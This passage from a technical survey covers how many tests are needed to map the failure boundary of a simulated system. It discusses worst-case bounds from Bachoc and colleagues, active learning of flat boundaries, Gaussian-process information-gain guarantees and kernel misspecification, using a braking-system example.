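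Bryan and colleagues could fit their kernel to several hundred thousand earlier simulations, which hardly anyone else can do. Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimate the kernel's settings after each test and use prior distributions to prevent large swings. This makes the search steadier but cannot reveal a failure region that no test has touched. Random tests can reveal one because they don't depend on the kernel. If a failure region fills 1% of the input space, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it, regardless of the number of inputs. With many inputs, however, a region can cover much of each input's range and still fill very little of the space. One that covers half the range of each of 20 inputs fills about a millionth of the space, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes around three million tests.

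## How many tests any method needs in the worst case

If the score can change arbitrarily between tests, no number of tests can guarantee finding every part of the failure boundary. In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) assume only that the score cannot change too abruptly. They then work out how many tests the best possible method needs on the function that is hardest for it, which is the sample complexity of the problem.

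Their other assumptions make testing easier. The inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, every test returns the exact score, and each new test may depend on all the earlier results. In one of their examples, a fluid dynamics simulation returns the maximum take-off weight of a Bombardier research aircraft for a given wing shape. The problem has 1 to 18 inputs, depending on how many design parameters the engineers leave free.

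### What counts as a correct map

Bachoc and colleagues call a set $S$ an $\epsilon$-approximation of the level set if

$$\{f = h\} \subseteq S \subseteq \{|f - h| \leq \epsilon\}.$$

The first inclusion means that $S$ contains every input at which the score equals the threshold. The second means that every input in $S$ has a score within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. For the braking system with $\epsilon$ at two metres, $S$ must include every condition under which the car stops after exactly 50 metres, and no condition under which it stops in less than 48 metres or more than 52.

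The more obvious measures of error don't guarantee either property. For example, a level set usually has zero volume, so an empty map would have zero error if error were measured by volume. The tolerance on the score resembles the one Gotovos and colleagues use, but their guarantee holds with high probability for functions drawn from a Gaussian process, while the guarantee here must hold for every function in the class. The same methods and rates also apply to approximating the failure region itself.

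### How large a boundary is

The packing number of a set $E$ at distance $r$ is the largest number of points in $E$ that all lie more than $r$ apart, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Halving $r$ roughly doubles the packing number of a line, quadruples that of a square and multiplies that of a $d$-dimensional cube by $2^d$. The rate at which the packing number grows as $r$ shrinks therefore gives the dimension of the set.

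Bachoc and colleagues prove that if a continuous score lies below the threshold at some inputs and above it at others, the packing number of the level set is at least a constant times $(1/r)^{d-1}$. Their proof takes a small ball of passing inputs and another of failing inputs, places a flat disc through the centre of each at right angles to the line between the centres, and joins the two discs with parallel segments. Each segment runs from a passing input to a failing one, so it crosses the boundary. A disc has $d-1$ dimensions, so it has room for about $(1/r)^{d-1}$ separated segments, each with its own crossing point.

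This explains why mapping a boundary is harder than optimisation. A function typically reaches its maximum at a few isolated points, and finding the maximum to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes between about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and $(1/\epsilon)^d$ tests, depending on the function's shape near those points. A boundary is a whole surface, and with ten inputs and $r = 0.1$, its packing number is of order $10^9$. Fewer tests can be enough if the score is smooth, because one test can then classify a whole neighbourhood.

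### Bisect and Approximate

The algorithm that Bachoc and colleagues propose, Bisect and Approximate, uses a smoothness number $\beta$ between 0 and 2 (unrelated to the multiplier in the straddle rule). At $\beta = 1$ the slope of the score has a known limit. At $\beta = 2$ the slope itself can change only at a limited rate, and values below 1 allow rougher functions. The algorithm starts with the whole cube and repeats four steps:

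1. Cut every remaining cube into $2^d$ equal cubes by halving each side. After round $i$ the sides have length $2^{-i}$.
2. Run one or more tests in each new cube.
3. Fit a simple local approximation $g$ to the results in each cube. The smoothness assumption guarantees that its error is at most $b\,2^{-\beta i}$ for a known constant $b$.
4. Discard every cube in which $g$ stays further than $b\,2^{-\beta i}$ from the threshold.

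At an input on the boundary, $g$ differs from the threshold by at most its maximum error, so the algorithm never discards a cube that contains part of the boundary. It outputs the inputs in the surviving cubes where $g$ is within $b\,2^{-\beta i}$ of the threshold. The true score at these inputs is at most $2b\,2^{-\beta i}$ from the threshold, which falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\frac{1}{\beta}\log_2(2b/\epsilon)$ rounds.

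For $\beta \leq 1$, the algorithm tests only the centre of each cube and uses that score as the approximation for the whole cube. For the braking system with friction 0.7 and a delay of half a second, with speeds from 0 to 40 m/s scaled to the unit interval, the stopping distance changes by at most 253 metres per unit. The tester must know this bound in advance. The first two rounds take six tests and discard nothing, because the tolerance is still 63 metres after the second. The third round tests eight intervals and keeps three, covering 15 to 30 m/s. The fourth tests six intervals and keeps the range from 17.5 to 27.5 m/s, which contains the true threshold of 23.0 m/s.

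Ordinary bisection would have found an interval 2.5 m/s wide with four tests instead of 20, but it could have missed a second range of failing speeds, which Bisect and Approximate would have found.

Cutting each cube into $2^d$ pieces requires too many tests when there are many inputs. The first round alone takes four tests with two inputs, 1,024 with ten and about a million with 20. The version for smoother scores tests all $2^d$ corners of every cube and interpolates between them. As written, this algorithm retests corners that cubes share, so its first round with 20 inputs would take about a trillion tests.

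### Where a failure can hide

In the worst case, Bisect and Approximate needs a number of tests of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/\beta},$$

and Bachoc and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can do better than this rate. The following table sets all constants to 1 and $\epsilon$ to 0.1.

| Inputs $d$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^2$ | $10$ |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ |
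| 20 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{10}$ |

If a simulator takes one second per test, $10^5$ tests take 28 hours and $10^{10}$ take 317 years.

The proof of the lower bound uses a small bump in the score, placed where no test has been run. If the score equals the threshold everywhere, the level set is the whole cube, and that is the only correct output. Adding one bump of height $2\epsilon$ moves the score at its peak so far from the threshold that a correct output must exclude the peak. The smoothness assumption requires the bump's width to be at least of order $\epsilon^{1/\beta}$, so the cube has room for about $(1/\epsilon)^{d/\beta}$ bumps that don't overlap.

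If the method runs fewer tests than there are places for a bump, at least one place contains no test. If the bump is there, every test returns the same score as it would without the bump, so the method chooses the same tests and produces the same output, which cannot be correct for both functions. Choosing tests at random doesn't avoid this problem. If there are at most half as many tests as places, there is at least one place where the method would miss the bump with probability at least one half.

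The argument also holds for a score that only stays close to the threshold, which is more realistic than one that equals it everywhere. A car that stops after 49 metres under all conditions, except in one small region where it needs 51, is just as hard to map if the tolerance is below one metre.

An evenly spaced grid attains the same worst-case rate, so no acquisition function can improve on the grid's exponent for the class as a whole. Suppose, for example, that $\beta = 1$ and the score changes by at most as much as the input does, so that it varies by at most 1 across the whole cube. The grid method divides each axis into ten parts, tests the centre of every cell, and keeps the cells whose centres score within 0.05 of the threshold. No score in a cell differs from the score at its centre by more than 0.05, so this gives a 0.1-approximation with exactly $10^d$ tests. An accuracy of 0.1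 is modest here, since it is a tenth of the largest possible range.

The lower bound is much less precise, and it matches the upper bound only in how fast the number of tests grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With ten inputs and $\beta = 1$, the constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of about $10^{33}$, and the lower bound applies only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/60. Bachoc and colleagues note that pointed spikes give a better constant than the smooth bumps in their proof. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, three spikes of height 0.2 and slope 1 fit along each axis, which gives 9 places to hide a spike with two inputs, 59,049 with ten and 3.5 billion with 20. So for ten inputs, the number of tests required is between 59,049 and ten billion. The table is best read as showing how the number of tests grows. Regardless of the constants, halving $\epsilon$ with ten inputs eventually multiplies that number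 by 1,024 if $\beta = 1$ and by 32 if $\beta = 2$.

More smoothness greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Bachoc and colleagues conjecture that the same formula holds for $\beta$ above 2. If so, a score with 20 inputs and $\beta = 5$ would need on the order of $10^4$ tests at $\epsilon = 0.1$. However, the constants could cancel this reduction. Even at $\beta = 2$, the constant in their upper bound contains a factor of $d^{d/2}$, which is 100,000 for ten inputs.

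These results apply to mapping the boundary for every function in the class. Guarantees that average over functions drawn from a Gaussian process can be much better, and random sampling estimates a failure probability with an accuracy that doesn't depend on the number of input variables.

### Functions on which adaptive tests help

A grid tests all parts of the input space equally densely, whereas Bisect and Approximate stops testing a cube once the scores in it are clearly far from the threshold. How many tests this saves depends on how much of the input space has a score close to the threshold. Bachoc and colleagues measure that amount with a number $d^*$, for which the packing number of the region $\{|f - h| \leq r\}$, at distance $r$, grows no faster than $(1/r)^{d^*}$ as $r$ shrinks.

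If the score crosses the threshold at a steady slope, this region is a layer with thickness proportional to $r$. About $(1/r)^{d-1}$ separated points fit into it, as they would on a surface, so $d^* = d-1$. The layer is thicker if the score flattens out as it crosses. For example, if the score behaves like the square of the distance to a flat boundary, with opposite signs on the two sides, the thickness is proportional to $\sqrt{r}$ and $d^* = d - \frac{1}{2}$. If the score stays near the threshold throughout the cube, $d^* = d$ and no part of the cube can be discarded.

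For $\beta$ between 1 and 2, the number of tests falls to order $(1/\epsilon)^{d^*/\beta}$, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $d^*$. But $d^*$ is at least $d-1$ for a boundary that separates passing from failing inputs, so at $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the number of tests falls by at most a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With 20 inputs, this reduces $10^{10}$ tests to about $3 \times 10^9$. Bachoc and colleagues call the improvement slight.

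Convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, achieve the full saving if their level set is well behaved. The threshold must lie some distance above the bottom of the bowl, and the edge of the cube must not cut the level set off. The score then rises steadily from its minimum and is close to the threshold only in a thin shell. For such functions with $\beta = 2$, the rate is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/2},$$

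and again no deterministic method can beat it. The proof takes a bowl whose level set is a sphere and puts a bump on the sphere, so shallow that the function remains convex. It still needs a test near every possible bump, but the bumps now have to fit on a surface instead of filling the cube.

The algorithm needs the smoothness and the constant $b$ as inputs, which is one practical difficulty. If the tester sets $b$ too low, the algorithm can discard part of the boundary. The open problems that Bachoc and colleagues list include designing an algorithm that determines both inputs itself.

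### When tests only return pass or fail

Some systems return only a label, and the theory then has to make its assumptions about the shape of the boundary instead of the score. Castro and Nowak assume a smooth boundary that each line in one direction crosses once, and their error rates also determine how many labels a given accuracy requires. With reliable labels and a boundary of smoothness $\alpha$, the order is

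$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/\alpha} \text{ for adaptive tests,} \qquad \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/\alpha + 1} \text{ for random tests,}$$

where $\epsilon$ now stands for the misclassified share. With ten inputs, $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 32,000 adaptive labels or 320,000 random ones. Adaptive tests always save a factor of $1/\epsilon$, which is 10 at this accuracy and 1,000 at an accuracy of 0.1%. With unreliable labels the saving shrinks, and it vanishes in the limit where labels in a wide band around the boundary are close to coin flips.

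The lower bound again relies on bumps, this time in the boundary. Dividing each of the $d-1$ directions along the boundary into $m$ parts gives $m^{d-1}$ patches, each of which may or may not have a bump about $m^{-\alpha}$ high. A label near one patch gives no information about the others, so a method that tests far fewer than $m^{d-1}$ patches has to guess the rest and misclassifies a fraction of the space of roughly $m^{-\alpha}$. In the example with ten inputs, $m$ is about 3.2, which gives roughly 32,000 patches.

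At $\alpha = 2$ this exponent equals the one for convex scores. In both cases the tester knows that there are no separate failure regions away from the main boundary. In the general problem a bump can be anywhere in the cube, so the exponent contains $d$ instead of $d-1$. Ruling out separate failure regions therefore lowers the dimension in the exponent by one, but this is often the assumption testers would least like to make. Smoothness reduces the exponent far more, since doubling $\alpha$ halves it.

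The tester needs to know $\alpha$ to choose the spacing of the lines in Castro and Nowak's line-search strategy. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) develops a variant that adapts to the boundary's smoothness.

### Flat boundaries

The number of tests needed is very different if the boundary is known to be flat. Suppose it also passes through the centre of the input space, so only its direction is unknown. The number of directions that differ noticeably at accuracy $\epsilon$ is a packing number, of order $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$. In the worst case, each label rules out at most half of the remaining directions, so any method needs at least about $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ labels. A footnote in the conference paper *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* (2005) makes this argument by counting how many small caps fit on the surface of a sphere.

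At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is about 33 labels for 10 inputs and 66 for 20. A general boundary requires a number of labels comparable to the packing number, because the tester has to visit the separated places one by one. When the boundary is flat, every label gives information about all of it, so the number of labels needed is only the logarithm of a packing number. If the score is linear and the tests return it without noise, $d + 1$ suitably placed tests determine it, or 21 tests for 20 inputs.

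Practical algorithms come close to this limit. The perceptron estimates the boundary's direction and corrects the estimate whenever it misclassifies an input. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, show that the standard version needs at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels even if it can choose which inputs to label, or about 10,000 for an error rate of 1%. Their version makes smaller corrections when the misclassified input lies closer to the estimated boundary, so the corrections shrink as the estimate improves. With a rule for choosing which inputs to label, it needs about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In ten dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, that is around 66, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

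*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) extends this kind of result to a broad family of input distributions that includes the Gaussian. Its algorithm works in rounds and labels only inputs near its current guess. For arbitrary distributions, the best efficient methods needed roughly $d^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels until *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) gave a nearly optimal method.

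### Rare failures and fixed pools of inputs

A flat boundary through the centre makes half of all inputs fail, and few systems are that bad. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on the failing side. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study flat boundaries in any position, with Gaussian inputs, and find that the number of labels is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{p}, \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right\} + d\log\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

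up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of finding one failure. It never exceeds $1/\epsilon$, because if failures are rarer than the accepted error, a map that labels everything safe is already accurate enough. With 20 inputs, one failure in a thousand and an accuracy of 0.01%, finding the first failure takes about 1,000 labels, and locating the boundary after that takes about 270.

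The first term can be avoided in two ways. A tester who already has a few random examples of failures, perhaps from incident records, can skip the search and use tests only to locate the boundary. If the labels are perfectly reliable, a tester can instead test inputs extremely far from normal conditions, where a flat boundary makes failures common. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that even a tiny amount of noise makes this second method fail. The method also requires the boundary to stay flat that far out, which seems unlikely in most engineering systems.

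The formula assumes that the tester can run a test at any input. Many methods instead choose from a fixed pool of random inputs, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this requires many more labels when $d$ is large. In a high-dimensional space, two random inputs almost always point in nearly perpendicular directions, so finding one failure gives the tester very little information about where in the pool the next one is. Each failure therefore takes about $1/p$ labels to find, and the tester needs roughly $d$ failures before their average points towards the failing side. With $d = 100$ and one failure in a thousand, the total is about 100,000 labels, compared with about 2,300 for the same accuracy as above when the tester can choose any input. Logarithmic factors narrow this gap slightly, and a pool that grows exponentially with $d$ would close it. AK-MCS also chooses from a pool with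 this geometry, but the bound does not apply to it directly because its tests return scores, which contain more information than labels.

Testing only points from a fixed pool can take many tests even when the system has just two input variables. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, place the pool's points on a convex curve, such as a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. If exactly one point fails, a tester confined to the pool may have to try nearly all of them. A tester who can also test points off the curve can trace the line and needs only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels.

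Knowing more about the direction of the boundary removes this problem. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that if a flat boundary has one of $D$ known directions, labelling a pool of $n$ points takes on the order of $D + \log n$ tests. If the system fails when a single unknown input crosses a threshold, the number is on the order of $d + \log n$. With 1,000 inputs and a million points, that is about 1,020 tests, nearly all of them to find which input matters. This is a simple case of a system in which few directions affect the output, a property that learned embeddings try to exploit more generally.

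Free choice of tests doesn't always help, though. Suppose a system has one input variable and fails only within some interval. Wang and Dughmi point out that finding the interval takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels whichever tests are run, because a short interval could be anywhere, like the bump in the lower bound for level sets. It's unknown which families of boundaries need only a logarithmic number of labels when the tester can choose any input. Wang and Dughmi show that the measure that answers this question for pools doesn't answer it here, and they offer only a conjecture about what should replace it.

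The number of tests needed depends more on the shape of the boundary than on the number of inputs. At an accuracy of 0.1%, finding a failing interval when a system has one input takes on the order of 1,000 tests, while locating a flat boundary through the centre of a 20-dimensional space takes about 200.

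## What a Gaussian process model lets one prove

The worst-case rates apply to a tester who knows only how abruptly the score can change. A Gaussian process model assumes more about the score, which lets one prove that the finished map is correct with high probability. The number of tests needed then depends on how much information tests can give about the score.

The assumption comes in two versions. In one, the score is a random draw from a GP whose kernel the tester knows. A 95% guarantee then means that the map is right in 95% of cases, over all the functions and measurement errors that the model could produce. In the other, the score is a fixed function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. If the prior mean is zero, this space contains every function that the GP's posterior mean can equal or approach. Each function has a norm, which is large if the function varies in ways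 that the kernel makes unlikely. When tests have no noise, a function of norm $B$ always lies within $B$ posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean.

Neither version includes the other. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, developed much of this theory for finding a function's maximum. They point out that random draws from a GP are rougher than the functions in its space and have infinite norm with probability one.

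### Information gain

A test at $x$ gives information about the score equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the GP's standard deviation before the test and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is that of the noise. If the noise is 0.1, a test gives 2.31 units where the GP's standard deviation is 1, 0.35 units where it is 0.1, and 0.005 units where it is 0.01. Adding these amounts over a whole series of tests gives their joint information about the function. The maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ is the largest total that any $N$ tests can reach:

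$$\gamma_N = \max_{|A| = N} \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \sigma_\varepsilon^{-2}\mathbf{K}_A\right),$$

where $\mathbf{K}_A$ holds the kernel values between the inputs in the set $A$. It depends on the kernel, the noise and the input space, but not on the scores.

Finding the most informative set of $N$ tests is computationally intractable in general, but Srinivas and colleagues show that always testing where the variance is largest gains at least 63% of $\gamma_N$. The variances don't depend on the test results, so a tester can apply this rule to the GP before running the system and divide the total information gain by 0.63 to get an upper limit on $\gamma_N$.

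### From information to a finished map

The guarantee in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* is for the algorithm that always tests the most ambiguous undecided input. Suppose the score is a draw from a known GP, scaled so that its prior variance is at most 1. The proof then takes four steps:

1. With the growing multiplier that the proof requires, here written $\beta_t$, the intervals at all $|D|$ inputs contain the true scores throughout the search, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
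2. An input's ambiguity is at most half the width of its interval, so it is at most $\beta_t\sigma(x)$. The largest ambiguity never rises, because the intervals only shrink and decided inputs drop out.
3. The variance at each tested input is at most $C = 2/\log(1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^{-2})$ times the information that the test gives. The squared ambiguities of the $N$ tested inputs therefore add up to at most $C\beta_N^2\gamma_N$.
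4. The last ambiguity is the smallest, so its square is at most the average, $C\beta_N^2\gamma_N/N$. Once this is below $\epsilon^2$, every remaining input gets a label.

The search therefore ends, at the latest, at the first $N$ for which

$$\frac{N}{\beta_N^2\,\gamma_N} \geq \frac{C}{\epsilon^2},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$, no mislabelled input has a score more than $\epsilon$ from the threshold. The correctness of the map comes entirely from the first step. The information gain only limits how long the search can last.

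That limit can be very loose. Suppose the score is a linear function of ten variables, the inputs fill a ball of radius 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The search must classify 10,000 inputs to an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Then $\gamma_N = 5\log(1 + 10N)$, and the search is guaranteed to end within about 240,000 tests. Yet ordinary least squares could estimate all 10,000 scores this accurately from 210 tests, with 21 along each of the ten axes.

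Most of the gap comes from the fourth step. The first ten or so tests remove nearly all the prior uncertainty and dominate the average, and the last ambiguity is far smaller than that average. The algorithm would probably stop after roughly 500 tests, because it stops once its intervals are narrow enough, regardless of the bound.

Bogunovic and colleagues prove a bound that depends better on the noise. It replaces $1/\epsilon^2$ with $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\epsilon^2$ plus a term that doesn't grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which helps when the required accuracy is much finer than the noise. With noise of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.001, the bound is about twenty times smaller if constants are ignored. However, one of its constants is 192, which more than cancels the reduction at these values.

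### How the number of inputs enters

The number of inputs $d$ does not appear in the guarantee directly, but it largely determines how fast $\gamma_N$ grows. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, explain the growth by splitting the GP into a series of features. These are fixed functions with independent random weights, whose variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ shrink along the series. For any number $D$ of features,

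$$\gamma_N \leq \frac{D}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N}{D\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right) + \frac{\delta_D N}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta_D$ limits the variance that the remaining features contribute at any input. Roughly speaking, $N$ tests can detect the features with variance above $1/N$, and each of these adds about $\log N$ to the total.

A linear function has only $d$ features. For the squared exponential kernel, the variance of the $m$-th feature falls like $\exp(-m^{1/d})$, so about $(\log N)^d$ features have variance above $1/N$. The Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter $\nu$. Setting $\nu = 1/2$ gives the rough kernel that Moss and colleagues used for runway detection, and the kernels approach the squared exponential as $\nu$ grows. Their variances fall more slowly, as a power of $m$, and about $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ features have variance above $1/N$.

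The table shows the resulting upper bounds at $N = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants.

| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_N$ | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d\log N$ | 14 | 69 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 2.5$ | $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}(\log N)^{2\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ | 29 | 190 |
| Squared exponential | $(\log N)^{d+1}$ | 330 | 1.7 billion |

With noise of 0.1, a test gives at most 2.31 units of information, so 1,000 tests can't give more than about 2,300. For ten inputs and a squared exponential kernel, the formula gives a value above this limit, so it isn't a useful bound for 1,000 tests. Its value falls below $N$ only after about $5 \times 10^{17}$ tests, compared with about 93 for two inputs.

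The squared exponential kernel can't be harder to learn in general than the rougher Matérn kernel, although the table also makes it look that way. With ten inputs, the formulas make the squared exponential kernel look easier only beyond about $10^{29}$ tests. They describe growth for enormous $N$, so the calculation with the largest-variance rule is a better guide to what a realistic number of tests can achieve.

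For very high accuracy, the choice of kernel matters a great deal. With a squared exponential kernel, the guarantee requires a number of tests of order $1/\epsilon^2$ times a power of a logarithm, and $d$ appears only in that power. With a Matérn kernel the order is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{2 + d/\nu},$$

again up to logarithms. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\nu = 2.5$, that is a million tests for ten inputs and ten billion for 20. Srinivas and colleagues had a weaker bound for Matérn kernels, with the exponent $d(d+1)/(2\nu + d(d+1))$ in $\gamma_N$. With ten inputs, the exponent was 0.96, which Vakili and colleagues lowered to 0.67. Earlier lower bounds show that only logarithmic factors remain to be gained.

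In all these formulas, $d$ is effectively the number of inputs along which the kernel allows the score to vary. If eight of the ten inputs have extremely long length-scales, $\gamma_N$ is close to its value for a problem with two inputs.

### Continuous input spaces

The guarantee of Gotovos and colleagues covers a finite set of inputs, $D$. A grid with ten values for each of ten inputs has $10^{10}$ points. This size has little effect on the number of tests, because $|D|$ enters only through a logarithm. After 100 tests, the multiplier on the standard deviation is 8.5, compared with 6.6 for a set of 10,000 points. But the computation becomes impossible, because the algorithm updates an interval at every undecided point after each test.

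Ngo and colleagues proved a guarantee for their 2024 rule that needs no grid. The rule's acquisition value is never more than $\sigma(x)/\epsilon$, so $\gamma_N$ limits its average over the search in the same way as before. The theorem has two conditions. The number of tests must satisfy

$$\frac{N}{\gamma_N} \geq \frac{\beta^2 C}{\epsilon^2},$$

and the last test must have the lowest acquisition value so far. Each input then gets a correct label, or a place among the undecided inputs with a score within $2\epsilon$ of the threshold, with probability at least $2\Phi(\beta) - 1$.

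That probability applies to each input separately. With $\beta = 1.96$ it is 95%, which allows 500 errors on average among 10,000 inputs. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* gives a guarantee that covers all inputs at once, which requires a larger multiplier. In the ten-input linear example, the condition on $N$ requires about 43,000 tests for undecided scores to lie within 0.1 of the threshold.

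The randomised straddle rule has a guarantee on the average error. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, define the loss at each input as zero if its label is correct and $|f(x) - h|$ if it is wrong, then average this over the whole input space. They show that the expected average loss after $N$ tests is at most $\sqrt{2C\gamma_N/N}$, for both finite and continuous spaces. In the linear example, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 4,700 tests. Missing a small failure region completely hardly changes the average, so the guarantee gives less protection against rare failures.

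Their experiments with five inputs also show that a convergence guarantee is a poor guide to performance early in a search. On two of three test functions, random testing had the best F1 score for roughly the first 250 to 300 of 500 tests, and the randomised rule caught up or moved ahead only by the end.

Shekhar and Javidi (2019), in *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, divide the space into cells as the search proceeds instead of using a fixed grid. For each cell, their algorithm computes upper and lower limits on the score by combining the GP's interval at the cell's centre with a bound $V$ on how much the score can vary within a cell of that size. It then picks the cell whose limits reach furthest from the threshold. If the uncertainty at the centre is smaller than $V$, another test there would help little, so the algorithm halves the cell along its longest side. Otherwise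 it tests the centre. A cell whose limits both lie on the same side of the threshold needs no further tests.

This resembles Bisect and Approximate, but each division produces two cells instead of $2^d$, and the computing time for a given budget grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The error bounds use the dimension of the region near the threshold, which can be lower than $d$. They also use the information gain of the cell centres, which Shekhar and Javidi can bound more tightly than $\gamma_N$ for Matérn kernels.

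The division into cells still can't be very fine when there are many inputs. For a squared exponential kernel, the proof limits the number of successive halvings to about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$, or five for 1,000 tests. With ten inputs, five halvings leave every cell covering the full range of at least five inputs.

### How close these methods are to the best possible

A guarantee based on $\gamma_N$ is the same for every score that the kernel allows, although some scores have boundaries that are much easier to find. Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, derive a lower bound for the particular score at hand. For a linear score and noise of variance 1, any algorithm that finds the exact failure region with high probability needs a number of tests of order

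$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{x}\ \frac{x^\top A(\lambda)^{-1}x}{(f(x)-h)^2}, \qquad A(\lambda) = \sum_x \lambda_x\, x x^\top,$$

where $\lambda_x$ is the share of tests at input $x$. The numerator is proportional to the variance of the prediction at $x$, and the denominator is the squared distance between the score and the threshold. Their ratio is large for inputs that are hard to classify. The best allocation of tests makes the ratio for the hardest input as small as possible.

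The tester can't compute this allocation in advance because it depends on the unknown score. Mason and colleagues' algorithm, MELK, approximates it in rounds. Each round halves the target distance from the threshold, computes the best allocation for the inputs still undecided, and runs all its tests before using any of the results. Because MELK computes an allocation only once per round, it can need much less computing than methods that optimise an acquisition function before every test.

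For linear scores, MELK's bound on the number of tests matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $B^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $B$ is the largest possible absolute score. Because of the $B^2$ term, the guarantee barely improves when the simulator has almost no noise. The constants are also large. In the linear example, with scores between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm as written could run about 17 million tests in its sixth round alone. It would still allocate those tests sensibly, close to the even spread over ten axes for which 210 tests were enough.

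Much less is known for general kernels. Vakili and colleagues cite lower bounds for optimisation when the score has bounded norm, but when the score is a random draw from the Gaussian process, they knew of a lower bound only for a single input variable.

### When the assumptions fail

In practice nobody knows the kernel, and testers estimate its length-scales from the same tests they use to map the failure boundary. Bogunovic and colleagues assume a known kernel in their proofs and leave the effect of a wrong or changing one to future work.

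The consequences depend on whether the assumed length-scale is too short or too long. Suppose the score has bounded norm under a squared exponential kernel with length-scale $\ell$, and the tester uses a shorter length-scale $\ell'$. The score still belongs to the new function space, and its norm grows by a factor of at most $(\ell/\ell')^{d/2}$. With ten inputs, halving all the length-scales can multiply the norm by up to 32. The guarantee still holds if the tester allows for the larger norm, but the intervals are wider and $\gamma_N$ is larger, so the search takes longer.

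A length-scale that is too long is more dangerous. In the earlier example, tests at 4 and 6 both returned −1, the prior mean. Suppose the true score at 5 is +1, a failure. A function through these three points can have a norm of about 2 with a length-scale of 0.5, but needs a norm of at least 25 with a length-scale of 3. A tester who uses the longer length-scale and assumes a norm below 5 would declare $x = 5$ safe with certainty. The proof would be valid, but only for functions with a norm below 5 at that length-scale, and the true score isn't one of them.

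The bounded-norm version doesn't require the score to be a typical draw from the GP, but it needs a larger multiplier when the tests are noisy and each one depends on earlier results. In Srinivas and colleagues' theorem, the square of the multiplier contains the term $300\gamma_N\log^3(N/\delta)$. Later work reduced the constants, but the multiplier still grows with $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, and Vakili and colleagues say it is unknown whether this growth is necessary. The four-step argument then requires $N$ to be at least on the order of $\gamma_N^2/\epsilon^2$. For Matérn kernels, this is possible only if $d < 2\nu$, so at $\nu = 2.5$ there is no guarantee for five or more inputs. Methods such as MELK avoid this problem by fixing a whole batch of tests before seeing the results.

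MELK's theorem also covers a score that is only close to a function in the space. If the score differs from a linear function by at most $m$, the algorithm can reliably classify only points whose scores are further from the threshold than a certain margin. This margin can be as large as $4m(2 + \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of input variables, and more tests do not shrink it. With a model error of 0.01, the margin can reach 0.21 on either side of the threshold for ten input variables and 0.48 for 100.

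The proofs also assume that the tester finds the exact maximum of the acquisition function. On a finite set, the tester can check every input. In a continuous space, the acquisition function usually has many local peaks, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the highest may be hard, although search heuristics work well in practice. The four-step argument still works if the chosen input always has at least half the largest ambiguity, but it then requires four times as many tests. A search over a few thousand random candidates in ten or more dimensions cannot guarantee even that, because it may miss a narrow peak.

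Like Gotovos and colleagues, other researchers have used a smaller multiplier in their experiments than their proofs require. Srinivas and colleagues divided the square of theirs by five, and Bogunovic and colleagues halved it for level sets. The smaller multipliers worked well on their test problems, but the theorems do not apply to them.

### Why the worst-case bounds still hold

The guarantees avoid the worst case behind the lower bound of Bachoc and colleagues by excluding the functions that cause it. That bound relies on a score that is flat everywhere except for one small bump. The function space of a squared exponential kernel contains no such score, because any function in it that is constant on a small region is constant everywhere. It does contain narrow bumps with nearly flat surroundings, but their norms are very large.

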